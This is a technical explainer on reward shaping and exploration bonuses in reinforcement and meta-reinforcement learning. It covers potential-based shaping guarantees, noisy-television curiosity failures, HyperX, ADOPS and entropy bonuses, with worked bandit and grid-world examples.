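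Lidayan and colleagues set both discount factors to 0.8 in the bandit. Rewards written by language models often lack this discount correction. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the generated rewards in its experiments do not enforce it and may include penalties for stagnation, so they are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The paper adds that giving a milestone bonus only once prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which policy scores best.

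Even when the discount factors match, the guarantee covers only the return at the training discount. This makes no difference in the bandit, where pulling the likelier arm is best at any discount. But the best caterpillar explores at γ = 0.95 and stays put at γ = 0.8. A designer who trained at 0.8 but cared about the return at 0.95 would get a caterpillar that stays put when it should explore, with or without shaping.

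### A potential of zero at the last step

In a task of n steps, the leftover γⁿφₙ does not vanish, and its size depends on where the agent ends up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Leaving out the term they share, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent earns more shaped reward by entering the state with a reward of 0.

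His remedy is to count the potential as zero wherever a trajectory stops, though the same state can keep its usual potential in trajectories that pass through it. He had earlier proposed giving no pseudo-reward on the final move, but that fails because the total still includes the potential of the state before that move. The problem also affects tasks that formally never end, because learning algorithms have to cut them off somewhere, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out.

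Lidayan and colleagues used this remedy in the bandit. Without it, the agent would keep 0.8¹⁰ times its final count, so one more count would be worth 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, measured from the start of the task. A reward on the tenth pull has a weight of 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.134, and switching to the better arm on that pull gains at most 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is also worth 0.8¹⁰. (The two are equal only because the discount factor happens to equal the gap between the payout probabilities.) To expect the full 0.8, the agent would have to be certain that its arm is bad, and no run of losses makes it certain. So without the remedy, the best algorithm would give its last pull to the first winner, whatever the evidence.

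The damage is small here because the best algorithm still follows the evidence on earlier pulls, when the extra count is further away. The first winner is the bad arm in about 6% of tasks, and one wasted pull in those tasks raises regret from 0.62 to about 0.67. Scaling up the potential does more damage, and above about three times the count, the best algorithm would also stay on the fourth pull after a win and two losses. With the zero in place, the scale has no effect on which algorithm is best.

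Longer tasks do not fix the problem. The leftover term becomes tiny when discounted to the start of the task, but so does the last reward, and an extra count on the last pull is still worth 0.8 of a reward on that pull.

Lidayan and colleagues also prove a bound for shaping without the zero. If the potential never exceeds φₘₐₓ in size, the best algorithm for the shaped reward over k steps loses at most

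2γᵏφₘₐₓ

of true discounted return over those steps. Two algorithms can differ in their leftover by no more than this, so the leftover can't make up for a bigger loss. If the task goes on after step k, they add the most that the later rewards could matter, and the bound becomes 2γᵏ(φₘₐₓ + Rₘₐₓγ/(1 − γ)), where Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward.

For the bandit, the first bound is too loose to be useful. The count reaches 10, so the bound is 2 × 0.107 × 10 ≈ 2.1, which is more than the roughly 1.8 of discounted return that an agent loses by picking arms at random. A count is never negative, so a designer can halve the bound to about 1.07, but that is still 60% of the loss from random play. The actual loss from the misplaced last pull is about 0.006. With 100 pulls and γ = 0.99, the bound would be about 73, in a task with at most 100 wins. The bound becomes useful when γᵏ is very small, but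 late mistakes then have almost no effect on the discounted return anyway.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when the potential is zero at the end of every episode, all trajectories that miss the goal have the same return, so the agent can't tell from its returns whether it came close. The paper therefore keeps nonzero potentials at the end, which speeds up learning more but gives up the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

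In meta-learning, the designer also has to know when the learning process ends. In Duan and colleagues' mazes, it ends with the last episode, when the agent loses its memory. A potential that measures what the agent has learned should not drop to zero after the first episode, because that knowledge is still useful in the second. If the designer does set it to zero there, the next episode's shaping must also start from a potential of zero. Otherwise the shaping reward subtracts the same potential twice, and the size of the second deduction depends on how the agent behaved.

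### Pseudo-rewards that the agent never observes

An RL² agent receives its last reward as an input. If the designer adds the pseudo-reward inside the simulated environment, the outer algorithm and the agent both receive the sum of the two rewards. In the bandit, a win on the first pull would then reach the agent as 1.8, and a loss on the sixth pull of the first winner as −0.2. After training, the pseudo-rewards stop and the agent receives only zeros and ones. The cancellation still holds for the training runs, but the network has learned to respond to shaped rewards that it no longer receives.

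Lidayan and colleagues avoid this by giving the pseudo-reward only to the meta-learner. A pseudo-reward computed from the history would give the agent no new information anyway, because the agent could compute it from what it has already seen.

A potential that uses hidden information is different, because observing it reveals that information. For example, with a potential of 1 after a pull of the good arm, the first pull brings a pseudo-reward of 0.8 if the arm is good and 0 if it is bad. An agent that sees the pseudo-reward therefore knows which arm is good after one pull. Its expected regret in training is 0.4, compared with 0.62 for the best possible agent that sees only the payouts. After training, the pseudo-reward is always 0, so the agent would infer that its first arm is bad and switch, even after a win. If it then stayed with the second arm, its regret would average 4, the same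 as for random play.

### The best algorithm and the one that training finds

The theorem ranks algorithms by expected return. It doesn't guarantee that gradient training will find the best one, or find it any faster.

An outer algorithm that judges each agent only by its total return over a whole task gets no help at all from a potential, since the payments add the same constant to every total. Any help has to come from what happens within the task. A2C favours actions that turn out better than its estimate of the return still to come, which is called the critic. With a critic V, the signal for an action that leads from history h to h′ is

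r + γV(h′) − V(h)

Under potential-based shaping, the reward becomes r + γφ(h′) − φ(h), and an exact critic's estimates become V(h) − φ(h). Substituting these into the formula cancels every φ, so the signal does not change. *Reward Shaping* makes the general point that such shaping preserves each action's advantage, which is its value compared with that of the best action.

So when the potential sped up learning in the bandit, it must have helped while the critic's estimates were still wrong. This fits the explanation by Lidayan and colleagues that A2C at first overvalues trying the other arm. *A Unified Framework* explains that in Q-learning with a separate stored value for each state and action, a potential has exactly the same effect as starting with higher value estimates, provided the rule for choosing actions depends only on the differences between values.

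A potential is therefore a first guess about value, and a bad guess can slow training down. The critic must also be able to learn the guess. In the bandit, the agent that stays with its first winner receives −9 on the last pull, while a true reward is at most 1. Until the critic learns to expect that penalty, it obscures the true rewards. The critic managed this in the runs with the potential, but it had only 10 pulls in which to learn the pattern.

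Experiments with larger networks show that details the theorem treats as irrelevant can matter. Adding a constant to the potential changes every return by the same amount, so in theory it does not change their ranking. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that such a shift improved shaping in deep reinforcement learning. A bonus that keeps the optimum intact can also have little effect. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) tested bonuses corrected in the style of potentials on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, and according to *A Unified Framework* they did no better than exploration without shaping.

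In meta-learning, finding the best algorithm may be harder than keeping it optimal under shaping. On Duan and colleagues' 50-armed bandits, training with the true reward alone stopped short of the best algorithm. Adding a BAMPF would leave the same algorithm optimal, but training could still fail to reach it.

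## Why a term can be safe in meta-training and unsafe in a single task

Most reinforcement learning has no meta-learner and trains an agent on one task for many episodes to get a good policy for that task. A potential that depends on the whole history never changes which learning algorithm is best in meta-training, but Lidayan and colleagues point out that in a single task it can make a bad policy optimal under the shaped reward.

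### What is left over when an episode ends

Meta-training scores a learning algorithm on its total reward over its whole lifetime in a task, and the potentials cancel over that lifetime. Ordinary training scores a policy on each episode separately. The agent returns to its starting position between episodes, but its history keeps growing, so a potential that depends on the history carries over into the next episode and may not cancel within a single one.

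For an episode of N steps, the shaped return is therefore

true return − φ(start) + γᴺφ(end)

The starting potential comes from earlier episodes and is the same for every policy, but the final potential depends on what the agent does in this episode.

Suppose the potential is the error in the agent's latest prediction of its next observation, with γ = 0.95 and 8 steps per episode. The agent has learned to predict everything around it except a television that shows random images, so the error is 1 in front of the television and 0 elsewhere. A policy that ends its episodes at the television gets 0.95⁸ × 1 ≈ 0.66 more shaped return per episode than one that ends them elsewhere.

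The next episode inherits a potential of 1, so it starts with a deduction of 1. A meta-learner sums the rewards of both episodes. Discounted to the start of the first episode, the deduction is worth −0.66, which exactly cancels the gain from ending at the television. In ordinary training, each episode is scored separately, and the next one loses 1 whatever its policy does. Ending at the television therefore always scores 0.66 higher. If going elsewhere earns less than 0.66 in true reward, the best policy under the shaped reward ends every episode at the television.

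*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that a guarantee for a state that includes the learner's history does not carry over to the original task.

### Potentials that never fall

Lidayan and colleagues prove that some history potentials are safe in a single task too. Their Theorem 4.3 requires that the potential be bounded and never decrease during training. Then for any tolerance ε > 0, there is a point in training after which the policy with the highest shaped return has a true return within ε of the best possible.

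The potential never falls and has an upper limit, so it must converge. After some training step H, it will therefore rise by less than ε in total. We then compare the policy with the highest shaped return after step H to the policy that is best for the true reward.

- Both policies start the episode with the same potential.
- The policy with the highest shaped return ends with a potential less than ε above the start.
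- The truly best policy ends with at least the starting potential, because the potential cannot fall.

The shaping therefore favours the chosen policy by less than γᴺε, which is too little to make up for a loss of ε in true return.

Both conditions are needed. The prediction error in the television example is bounded, but it falls whenever the agent looks away, so the agent can raise it again in every episode. A count of the distinct images the agent has seen never falls, but it has no limit if the television never repeats an image. An agent that sees eight new images per episode would then gain 0.66 × 8 ≈ 5.3 from them every episode, however long training lasts.

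In a single task, the guarantee is approximate and holds only after step H, and the theorem cannot be used to tell when that step has passed. This is weaker than the guarantee for meta-learning, where the best algorithm stays exactly the same from the start of training. If a potential can rise by at most 100 in total, it can rise by 1 or more in at most 100 episodes, but some of those episodes may come very late. Before step H, the shaped reward can favour a policy that raises the potential over one that earns more true reward. An exploration bonus is meant to have this effect, and the theorem allows it for a limited time.

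The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. With γ = 0.99, the final potential is discounted to 0.37 of its value in an episode that stops after 100 steps, and to 0.13 in one that lasts 200. A policy could therefore gain by ending episodes early, even after the potential had stopped rising. To prevent this, Lidayan and colleagues add all the pseudo-rewards that the missing steps would have brought when an episode ends early.

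### A hundred levers

Lidayan and colleagues first tested such a potential on a task with one state and 100 levers. One lever always gives a reward of 10, and the others give nothing. The learner was DQN (deep Q-network), which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It pulled levers at random for the first 20 steps, then reduced the share of random pulls to 5% over the next 100 steps. The task had no episodes, the discount factor was 0.9, and each condition had 32 training runs.

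In one condition, DQN received only the true reward. In another, it also received a shaping reward that used the number of different levers tried so far as its potential. In the third, it received a direct bonus of 10 times the entropy of its last ten pulls. Entropy measures how spread out the pulls are, from 0 if all ten were on the same lever to about 2.3 if they were on ten different ones.

With the potential, the agent tried more levers than with the true reward alone but still learned to pull the rewarding lever at every step. With the entropy bonus, it kept leaving that lever to pull others, which earned more shaped reward but less true reward than staying.

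The bonus strongly favoured leaving the rewarding lever. An agent that always pulls that lever gets 10 per step and no bonus. An agent that cycles through ten levers, including the rewarding one, gets an average true reward of 1 per step and a bonus of about 23. Its total of about 24 is more than twice as high, although it earns a tenth of the true reward.

The potential has a much smaller effect. If the agent has tried n levers, it gives 0.9n − n for a repeat pull and 0.9(n + 1) − n for a new lever, so a new lever always earns 0.9 more. The agent can earn that extra 0.9 only once per lever, while the rewarded lever gives 10 on every pull.

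The lever task has no episodes, so there is no leftover to exploit and the task does not test the danger that Theorem 4.3 deals with. It is difficult for another reason, which is that the pseudo-reward for a repeat pull falls from −2 when the agent has tried 20 levers to −8 when it has tried 80. DQN trains on batches drawn from all its past pulls, so if the stored pulls keep their original pseudo-rewards, early pulls look better than late ones for reasons unrelated to the levers. *A Unified Framework* notes that the shaping theorems leave open how a learner copes with rewards that change during training. DQN coped here, but the task is very simple.

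### Mountain Car

Mountain Car is a standard test problem in which a car in a valley has to reach a flag on one of the slopes. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so the car has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. The reward is −1 at every step, and an episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which, like A2C, trains a policy together with a critic. They ran training 10 times for each condition.

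When Lidayan and colleagues added distance from the lowest point of the valley as a direct bonus, with a weight of 4, the cars travelled further from the bottom early in training but had learned to avoid the flag by the end. Distance seems a natural thing to reward, since the car has to get high up on both sides. However, at distance d from the bottom, the shaped reward for a step is 4d − 1, which is positive whenever d is above 0.25. A car that stays far enough out on average keeps accumulating reward until the episode ends, so reaching the flag would cut off that reward. Lidayan and colleagues note that whether the direct bonus is harmful depends on its weight.

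Lidayan and colleagues next used the current distance as an ordinary potential on states, with a weight of 10 and a value of zero at the end of each episode. The cars no longer avoided the flag, but they learned no faster than without shaping. They suggest this is because the car has to roll back down to gain momentum, which makes the potential cancel the earlier reward.

The version that worked used the car's greatest distance so far as the potential, also with a weight of 10. Rolling back brings no extra penalty because the record stands. This potential meets both conditions of Theorem 4.3 because the width of the track limits it and it never falls. PPO ran 16 copies of the environment in parallel, and each copy carried its record over from one episode to the next. Lidayan and colleagues smoothed the potential so that each step moves it only halfway to a new record, because a car sometimes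 sets a record by luck before it can get that far reliably. With this potential, PPO learned to reach the flag sooner and did not learn to avoid it.

The experiment doesn't show why this potential worked better than the potential on states, because the two differ in two ways. This potential tracks a record and carries over between episodes, while the potential on states tracks the current distance and drops to zero between episodes. Testing a record that resets each episode would have separated the two effects. Lidayan and colleagues also say that the record potential is safe at any weight. Their proof shows that this is eventually true, but a larger weight makes every rise in the potential larger, so the shaping may take longer to become negligible.

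### Splitting curiosity into two safe parts

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues introduced curiosity, a widely used exploration bonus. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation and receives the model's prediction error as a reward. The error should shrink as the agent gets to know a place, so the agent should move on. But the error never shrinks for something random, a failure known as the noisy television problem.

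Lidayan and colleagues recreated it with a row of eight states, numbered 0 to 7. The agent starts in state 0, and the only true reward is in state 7. It can move left, move right or watch television. Watching does nothing except in states 1 and 2, where it sends the agent to one of those two states at random. Episodes last 8 steps and state 7 is seven moves away, so the agent can waste at most one step.

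The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for each action in each state, with a discount factor of 0.95. Its prediction model predicted whichever next state had occurred most often. The curiosity bonus was η/2 times the distance between the predicted and actual next states, where η is the weight. The model predicts any transition correctly after one visit, except watching television, where it is wrong half the time however often the agent watches. With η = 4, watching television therefore earns an average bonus of 1 per step indefinitely.

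With η at 4 or more, the agent reliably learned to watch television, which gave it a high shaped return but a true return of almost zero. In state 3, it valued moving back towards the television more than moving on towards the reward.

Using the prediction error directly as a potential would be safe in meta-training, but it would be unsafe in a single task because the error goes up and down. Lidayan and colleagues instead split curiosity into one reward for reaching unfamiliar states and another for learning how the environment works.

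**Unfamiliar states.** The potential is the error of a model that stays fixed during an episode. In the test, this error was set by hand to 0 in state 0, 1 in states 1 to 3, and 3 in states 4 to 7. Moving from state 3 to state 4 then gives a shaping reward of 0.95 × 3 − 1 = 1.85, and moving back gives −2.05. Each step spent watching television gives 0.95 − 1 = −0.05. Because the potential depends only on the current state, the 1999 theorem covers it, provided the potential is zero at the end of the episode.

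The term for learning the dynamics uses the history. Its potential is how much the prediction model has improved on a fixed set of transitions since the start of training. Lidayan and colleagues take the highest value so far, smoothed as in Mountain Car, so the potential never falls. It is also bounded, because the error on a fixed set of transitions can't drop below zero. Watching television can't keep raising it, because the next random state stays unpredictable even with practice. In the test, the fixed set included several television transitions, and the potential had a weight of 5.

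Averaged over 20 training runs, the agent with both parts found the reward in state 7 sooner than the agent without pseudo-rewards and did not learn to watch television. Each part also helped on its own. With shaping, the agent learned to value moving right from state 3 long before it received any true reward.

The hand-set errors favour the method because they are largest in the half of the row that contains the reward, so the novelty potential also points towards the goal. A trained model's errors would not necessarily be largest there, and a potential that pointed elsewhere would still be safe but could slow learning down.

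In a longer task, both parts would stop helping once the fixed model and the fixed set of transitions were out of date. Lidayan and colleagues suggest refreshing them every few batches of training, but never within an episode. The guarantee of Theorem 4.3 also requires the set of transitions to stay the same for enough episodes for the potential to converge.

### Taking the bonus back before the episode ends

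Another approach removes the leftover by making each episode's pseudo-rewards add up to zero. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, pay any exploration bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, and then subtract all of it. For bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on in an episode of N steps, the last pseudo-reward is

−(F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …) / γᴺ⁻¹

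The division offsets the discounting of the last step. The best policy stays the same from the start of training, and the potential doesn't have to rise or be bounded. But the method requires that no bonus depend on the agent's later actions. This rules out empowerment, a bonus for states where the agent's future actions have a large effect.

The deduction is delayed because the bonus would give the agent no guidance if it were deducted immediately. But a long run of positive bonuses followed by one large penalty can teach the agent that places it reaches late in an episode are bad. To avoid this, Forbes and colleagues also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus from each bonus so that the final deduction is about zero on average.

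Both versions were tested in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The only true reward is 1 at the goal. The exploration bonus for standing on a square is α/n on the nth visit. With γ = 0.995, waiting one step reduces the discounted goal reward by at most 0.005. With α = 0.025, a second step on the same square earns 0.0125, a third 0.0083 and a fourth 0.00625, so under the plain bonus the agent gains by waiting three steps on a new square.

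*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* also tests versions that subtract each bonus a fixed number of steps after adding it, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. The table shows the results for α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, with 10 million training steps per method.

| Bonus | Training steps until convergence | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | did not converge | – |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
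| Subtracted at the end | did not converge | – |
| Subtracted at the end, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Subtracted 10 steps later, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Subtracted 1 step later, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| Subtracted 1 step later | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

In an easier setting, agents trained without a bonus needed about 36 steps per episode. So subtracting the bonus at the end made training much faster but left the agent well short of the best policy, even though the proof guarantees that the best policy is unchanged. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* suggests that a long delay can mislead the agent so badly that it doesn't fully recover in the training time available. The reported spread is across 16 parallel processes, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between separate training runs.

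Lidayan and colleagues object to subtracting the bonus at the end of each episode when the bonus measures information. What an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next, and the subtraction gives it no credit for that knowledge. The subtraction is safe, but they argue that it makes the bonus a worse guide for learning. In Mountain Car, a record that carries over between episodes rewards the car only for going further than ever before, whereas a record that resets would reward it in every episode for repeating what it can already do, then take the reward back. Neither group compared the two approaches on the same task, so there is no evidence yet of how much the lost information affects learning.

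The subtraction has a more serious problem in long episodes. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, where an episode can last 4,500 steps, using a bonus called random network distillation (RND). RND rewards an agent for reaching states unlike those a network was trained on. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, dividing by γᴺ⁻¹ multiplies the final deduction by about 10¹⁹. The agent almost immediately learned to stand still and never scored a point. Subtracting each bonus one step later worked better, but still did worse than plain RND.

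### Correcting the bonus only where it changes the choice

The same paper proposes a different method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which leaves most of the bonus in place. The agent has one critic for the true reward and another for the bonus. ADOPS changes a bonus only when adding it would make an action look better than the current policy while the true reward alone makes it look worse, or vice versa.

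Suppose the critics estimate that the current policy will earn a true return of 10 plus 1 in bonuses. One action has an expected true return of 9 but would bring 3 in bonuses. Its total of 12 exceeds the policy's 11, so ADOPS lowers the bonus by slightly more than 1, which brings the total just below 11. If the action's expected true return had been 10 or more, ADOPS would not have changed the bonus.

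ADOPS does not conflict with the BAMDP theorem, which is about pseudo-rewards that have to be safe in every task. ADOPS uses estimates of the true return in the current task, so it can allow bonuses that would be harmful in other tasks. Lidayan and colleagues' objection does not apply to it because it works without episodes and does not take the bonus back at the end of an episode.

The correction's guarantee assumes that the critics' value estimates are accurate and that the training algorithm does not settle on a policy when a small change to it would clearly be better. The critics are poor early in training on Montezuma's Revenge, so the paper also tested a version that phases the correction in gradually. Both versions, with 20 runs each, scored higher than older methods that keep the optimal policy unchanged, though some of those methods had only 10 runs or one. The gradual version also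 beat plain RND (p = 0.038).

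## Exploration bonuses during meta-training

In a single task, an exploration bonus helps an agent find a reward. In meta-training, a bonus also has to help with meta-exploration, the search over learning strategies. When the true reward is sparse, as in the treasure example, that search can miss the best strategy.

The reward the agent loses in this search doesn't matter to the designer, because nobody uses the agent until training is over. The designer can therefore reward behaviour during training that would be wasteful in the finished agent, as long as that agent doesn't keep it.

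### The two bonuses in HyperX

HyperX (Zintgraf et al., 2021) adds two bonuses to an earlier method, VariBAD. In VariBAD, an encoder network compresses the agent's history in a task into a short vector b, which represents the agent's belief about the task. A decoder network learns to predict rewards and next states from b, so b has to carry information about the task. The policy receives b and the physical state s.

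The first bonus rewards new combinations of state and belief. It uses random network distillation, in which a network f learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network g on everything the agent has visited so far:

novelty bonus = ‖f(s, b) − g(s, b)‖²

The bonus is the error a trained network makes when copying the output of a fixed random network for a given pair of state and belief. This error is small for familiar pairs and large for unfamiliar ones. Because the pair includes the agent's belief about the task, the agent can get a large bonus for returning to a familiar state when it knows something different. This encourages it to try different ways of finding things out.

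Early in training, however, the belief vector carries little information, so the novelty of a belief is not yet a useful signal. The second bonus is therefore the decoder's error on the reward and state the agent has just observed, which rewards the agent for visiting places where the encoder needs more data. Unlike curiosity, which rewards errors in predicting what comes next, this bonus rewards errors in reconstructing what the encoder has already received. Random outcomes therefore need not keep the bonus high forever, although some error can remain because the belief vector has only 5 to 25 numbers.

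The outer algorithm then maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ (true reward + λₕ × novelty bonus + λₑ × error bonus) ]

Neither bonus is potential-based, so either could change which learning algorithm is best. Zintgraf and colleagues expect both bonuses to shrink as the networks improve, but also lower the weights on the bonuses during training so that the agent doesn't keep exploring for its own sake afterward.

### Treasure Mountain

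Zintgraf and colleagues turned the treasure example into a task called Treasure Mountain. The treasure lies somewhere on a circle of radius 1, and the mountain is a smaller circle at its center. The agent starts at the bottom of the large circle and has 100 steps. It gets a reward of 10 for every step it spends at the treasure and a penalty of about 5 for every other step. The penalty rises to 5.5 at the summit, the only place where the agent can see the treasure's coordinates.

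By a rough count from these dimensions, an agent that walks round the circle takes about 27 steps on average to reach the treasure, and one that climbs first takes about 17. Each step saved replaces a penalty of 5 with a reward of 10, so climbing gains about 150 before discounting, while the extra penalty on the mountain is only about 2.

Even so, VariBAD and RL² learned to walk round the circle in all 10 training runs, while HyperX learned to climb in all 10. At first the HyperX agent explored along the circle. Then it discovered the summit and stayed there, and its true return fell. The error bonus was high at the summit because the decoder couldn't yet predict the coordinates that appear there. By the end of training, the agent climbed, read the coordinates and went straight to the treasure.

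The encoder learned to interpret the coordinates from data the agent collected on the summit, even though the time spent there looks like a failure. If the error bonus had stayed high at full weight, the agent might have remained there.

Removing one bonus at a time shows that they have different effects. With only the novelty bonus, the agent always ended up walking round the circle, because it stopped visiting the summit before the encoder had learned to interpret the view. With only the error bonus, the agent learned to climb in 7 of 10 runs.

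### When familiar places become worth visiting again

In another of their tasks, three small rooms contain three hidden goals. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it stands on the first goal, 10 for the second and 100 for the third. The second goal gives its reward only after the agent has reached the first, and the third only after the second. The third goal is in the middle room, where the agent started.

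VariBAD learned to stay on the first goal. VariBAD with a novelty bonus on physical states alone learned to find the second goal and stay there. Only HyperX found the third. The agent had already visited the middle room many times before reaching the second goal, so a bonus on states gave it no reason to go back. HyperX's bonus also depends on the agent's belief, which changes when the agent finds the second goal, so the middle room counts as new again. Zintgraf and colleagues trained each method only three times.

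The state bonus can't have made staying on the second goal optimal, because the squares there were familiar too. Going back takes about ten moves and gives up about 100 in reward, but the agent recovers that in one or two steps on the third goal. The bonus failed to guide training to the better strategy.

The clearest comparison uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that has to run forwards in half of the tasks and backwards in the other half. It gets no reward for running until it is more than 5 units from its starting point. The best strategy is to run far enough in one direction to find out which task it is, then turn round if the direction was wrong.

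Six methods without exploration bonuses scored between −1.1 and −0.1, while HyperX scored 820. To find out why, Zintgraf and colleagues trained an agent that received the exact belief at every step. This belief gave each direction equal probability until the agent saw a reward, and gave the correct direction probability 1 afterwards.

| Bonus | Return with the exact belief | Return with a learned belief |
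|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | −1.1 |
| Novelty of the state | 639 | – |
| Novelty of state and belief | 824 | 462 |
| Decoder error | – | −0.7 |
| Novelty of state and belief, plus decoder error | – | 820 |

Even with a perfect belief about the task, the agent learned nothing useful without a bonus, so the difficulty was in meta-exploration rather than in inferring the task. Agents trained with the state bonus left the central zone, but when they had gone the wrong way they returned to it and stayed there, because ground they had covered before finding out the direction no longer counted as new.

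These bonuses help only when ordinary training explores too little. On two robot-arm tasks, reaching and pushing, VariBAD succeeded every time without them, even with sparse rewards. On a harder pick-and-place task with frequent rewards, 9 of 20 HyperX runs learned something, compared with 6 of 20 for VariBAD. When the rewards in that task were sparse, only 1 of 20 runs succeeded with each method.

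### Reducing a bonus to zero

An exploration bonus can make a worse algorithm optimal, as the repetition bonus did in the two-armed bandit. It can also keep the agent from ever finding the best algorithm, even when that algorithm scores highest. Lowering the bonus's weight to zero solves only the first problem.

At weight λ, the best algorithm A can fall short of the Bayes-optimal algorithm A* on true return by no more than the extra bonus it collects:

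J(A*) − J(A) ≤ λ (B(A) − B(A*))

If the total bonus is bounded, the loss of true return shrinks to zero as the bonus weight λ does. This guarantees a good result if training finds the best algorithm at every weight. But gradient training starts each stage from the agent the previous stage produced, which may be far from the optimum for the new weight.

The main danger of leaving the bonus in place is over-exploration, where the agent keeps gathering information after it is no longer worth the reward given up to get it. Some over-exploration disappears on its own, as it did in the unshaped bandit runs of Lidayan and colleagues. An exploration bonus in those runs would have encouraged the agents to keep over-exploring.

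Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found tasks in which HyperX fails although its bonus does reach zero. One is a dark 9 × 9 grid with eight hidden objects, which the agent can revisit over ten short episodes. Each object has a reward drawn evenly from between −4 and 2. An average object is therefore worth −1, and only a third of them have a positive reward, which averages 1. If the agent steps on a new object and then returns to it in n later episodes whenever it was good, its expected gain is

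−1 + n/3

So exploring increases the agent's total reward only if it can return more than three times, which is more than a third of the nine remaining episodes. An untrained agent can't do that reliably, so exploring lowers its total reward, and training teaches it to avoid exploring. It then never collects the experience it would need to learn to return.

RL² and VariBAD learned to stay almost still and scored 0.2. HyperX scored −0.2. Norman and Clune's method, which trains separate policies for exploring and exploiting, scored 2.0. HyperX's return rose slowly during training, but only because its exploration bonus shrank, giving the agent less reason to walk into bad objects. When the bonus was nearly gone, the agent mostly stood still. Runs ten times as long and a tenth as long ended the same way.

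Standing still isn't the best algorithm for the true reward, since a score of 2.0 is possible. The bonus got the agent to move, but mainly over squares it had already visited, and the agent did not learn to use what it found. The comparison may slightly understate HyperX's performance because Norman and Clune used the default settings from its published code, though they say the variations they tried didn't help. HyperX is sensitive to some settings. In HalfCheetah, its return ranged from 108 to 883 when only the learning rate of the novelty network was changed.

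When Norman and Clune made every object in the grid harmless, with rewards between 0 and 2, all the methods explored. VariBAD scored 9.6 and HyperX 7.5, so HyperX's exploration bonus gave no advantage there either.

Grigsby and colleagues avoid the need to fade out a bonus during training. Their method, MetaBFM, uses a curiosity reward that decays within each trial of several episodes, so the agent keeps getting rewards for finding new places in each new task. The reward for one part of the training objective is

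(1 − β) × curiosity + β × true reward

One method varies β, the balance between the true reward and the exploration bonus, during training and gives its current value to the policy as an input. A user can then set β to 1 for behaviour trained on the true reward alone, or to 0 for exploration. On a set of 45 robot-arm skills, the policy with β at 1 did about as well as ordinary meta-learning on the training tasks. It mostly repeated its first attempt from one episode to the next, whereas with β at 0 it kept reaching new parts of the table.

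This keeps the bonus out of the objective for the reward-following setting, although one network still has to learn all the settings. The user also has to decide when the agent should stop exploring, whereas a Bayes-optimal algorithm would decide that from its observations.

Instead of adding a bonus, some designers ignore the reward from exploration episodes. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes an option to do this for chosen episodes when updating a search agent. This also changes which algorithm is best. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a robot chef. If the first few attempts don't count, the best chef searches every drawer and the pantry before cooking anything, but if every attempt counts, it looks for utensils while the water boils.

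### Entropy bonuses

The commonest added term in reinforcement learning is an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. If a policy takes action a with probability π(a), its entropy is

H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

With two actions, the policy's entropy H is 0 when it always makes the same choice and about 0.69 when it picks evenly. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers add an entropy bonus because policy-gradient training can settle on nearly fixed behaviour too early and keep reinforcing its first choices.

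An entropy bonus can change the best algorithm because it is not a difference of potentials, and its total over a task depends on how the agent behaves. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) defines the objective as the expected sum of rewards plus a weight times the entropy at each step, and notes that this matches ordinary reinforcement learning only as the weight goes to zero.

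The size of the effect is easy to work out for a bandit. Suppose the agent already knows which of two arms is better, and that arm's average reward is higher by Δ. With an entropy weight λ, the best policy still pulls the worse arm with probability

1 / (1 + e^(Δ/λ))

The table gives this probability for two pairs of arms.

| Entropy weight λ | Arms that pay 90% and 10% of the time | Arms that pay 60% and 40% of the time |
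|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 12% |
| 0.05 | under 0.01% | 1.8% |

In the 10-pull bandit with a bonus weight of 1, an agent that knew the good arm from the start would still have a regret of about 2.5, compared with 0.62 for the Bayes-optimal agent, which has to find it. At a weight of 0.05, the bonus makes almost no difference when the arms' expected rewards are far apart and a small difference when they are close. A weight that is harmless for one set of tasks can therefore cause over-exploration in another with more evenly matched choices.

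Published work varies in whether the entropy weight falls during training. Wang and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0 in all their bandit experiments, but kept it at 0.05 and 0.001 in two experiments with tasks that involve moving between states. Zintgraf and colleagues list a fixed entropy weight for each environment, between 0.0001 and 0.1, with no schedule for lowering it. They do lower the weights of their two exploration bonuses, so their final agents trained on the true reward plus a small entropy bonus. They also rescaled the rewards in most environments, so the effect of these weights can't be read from the table above.

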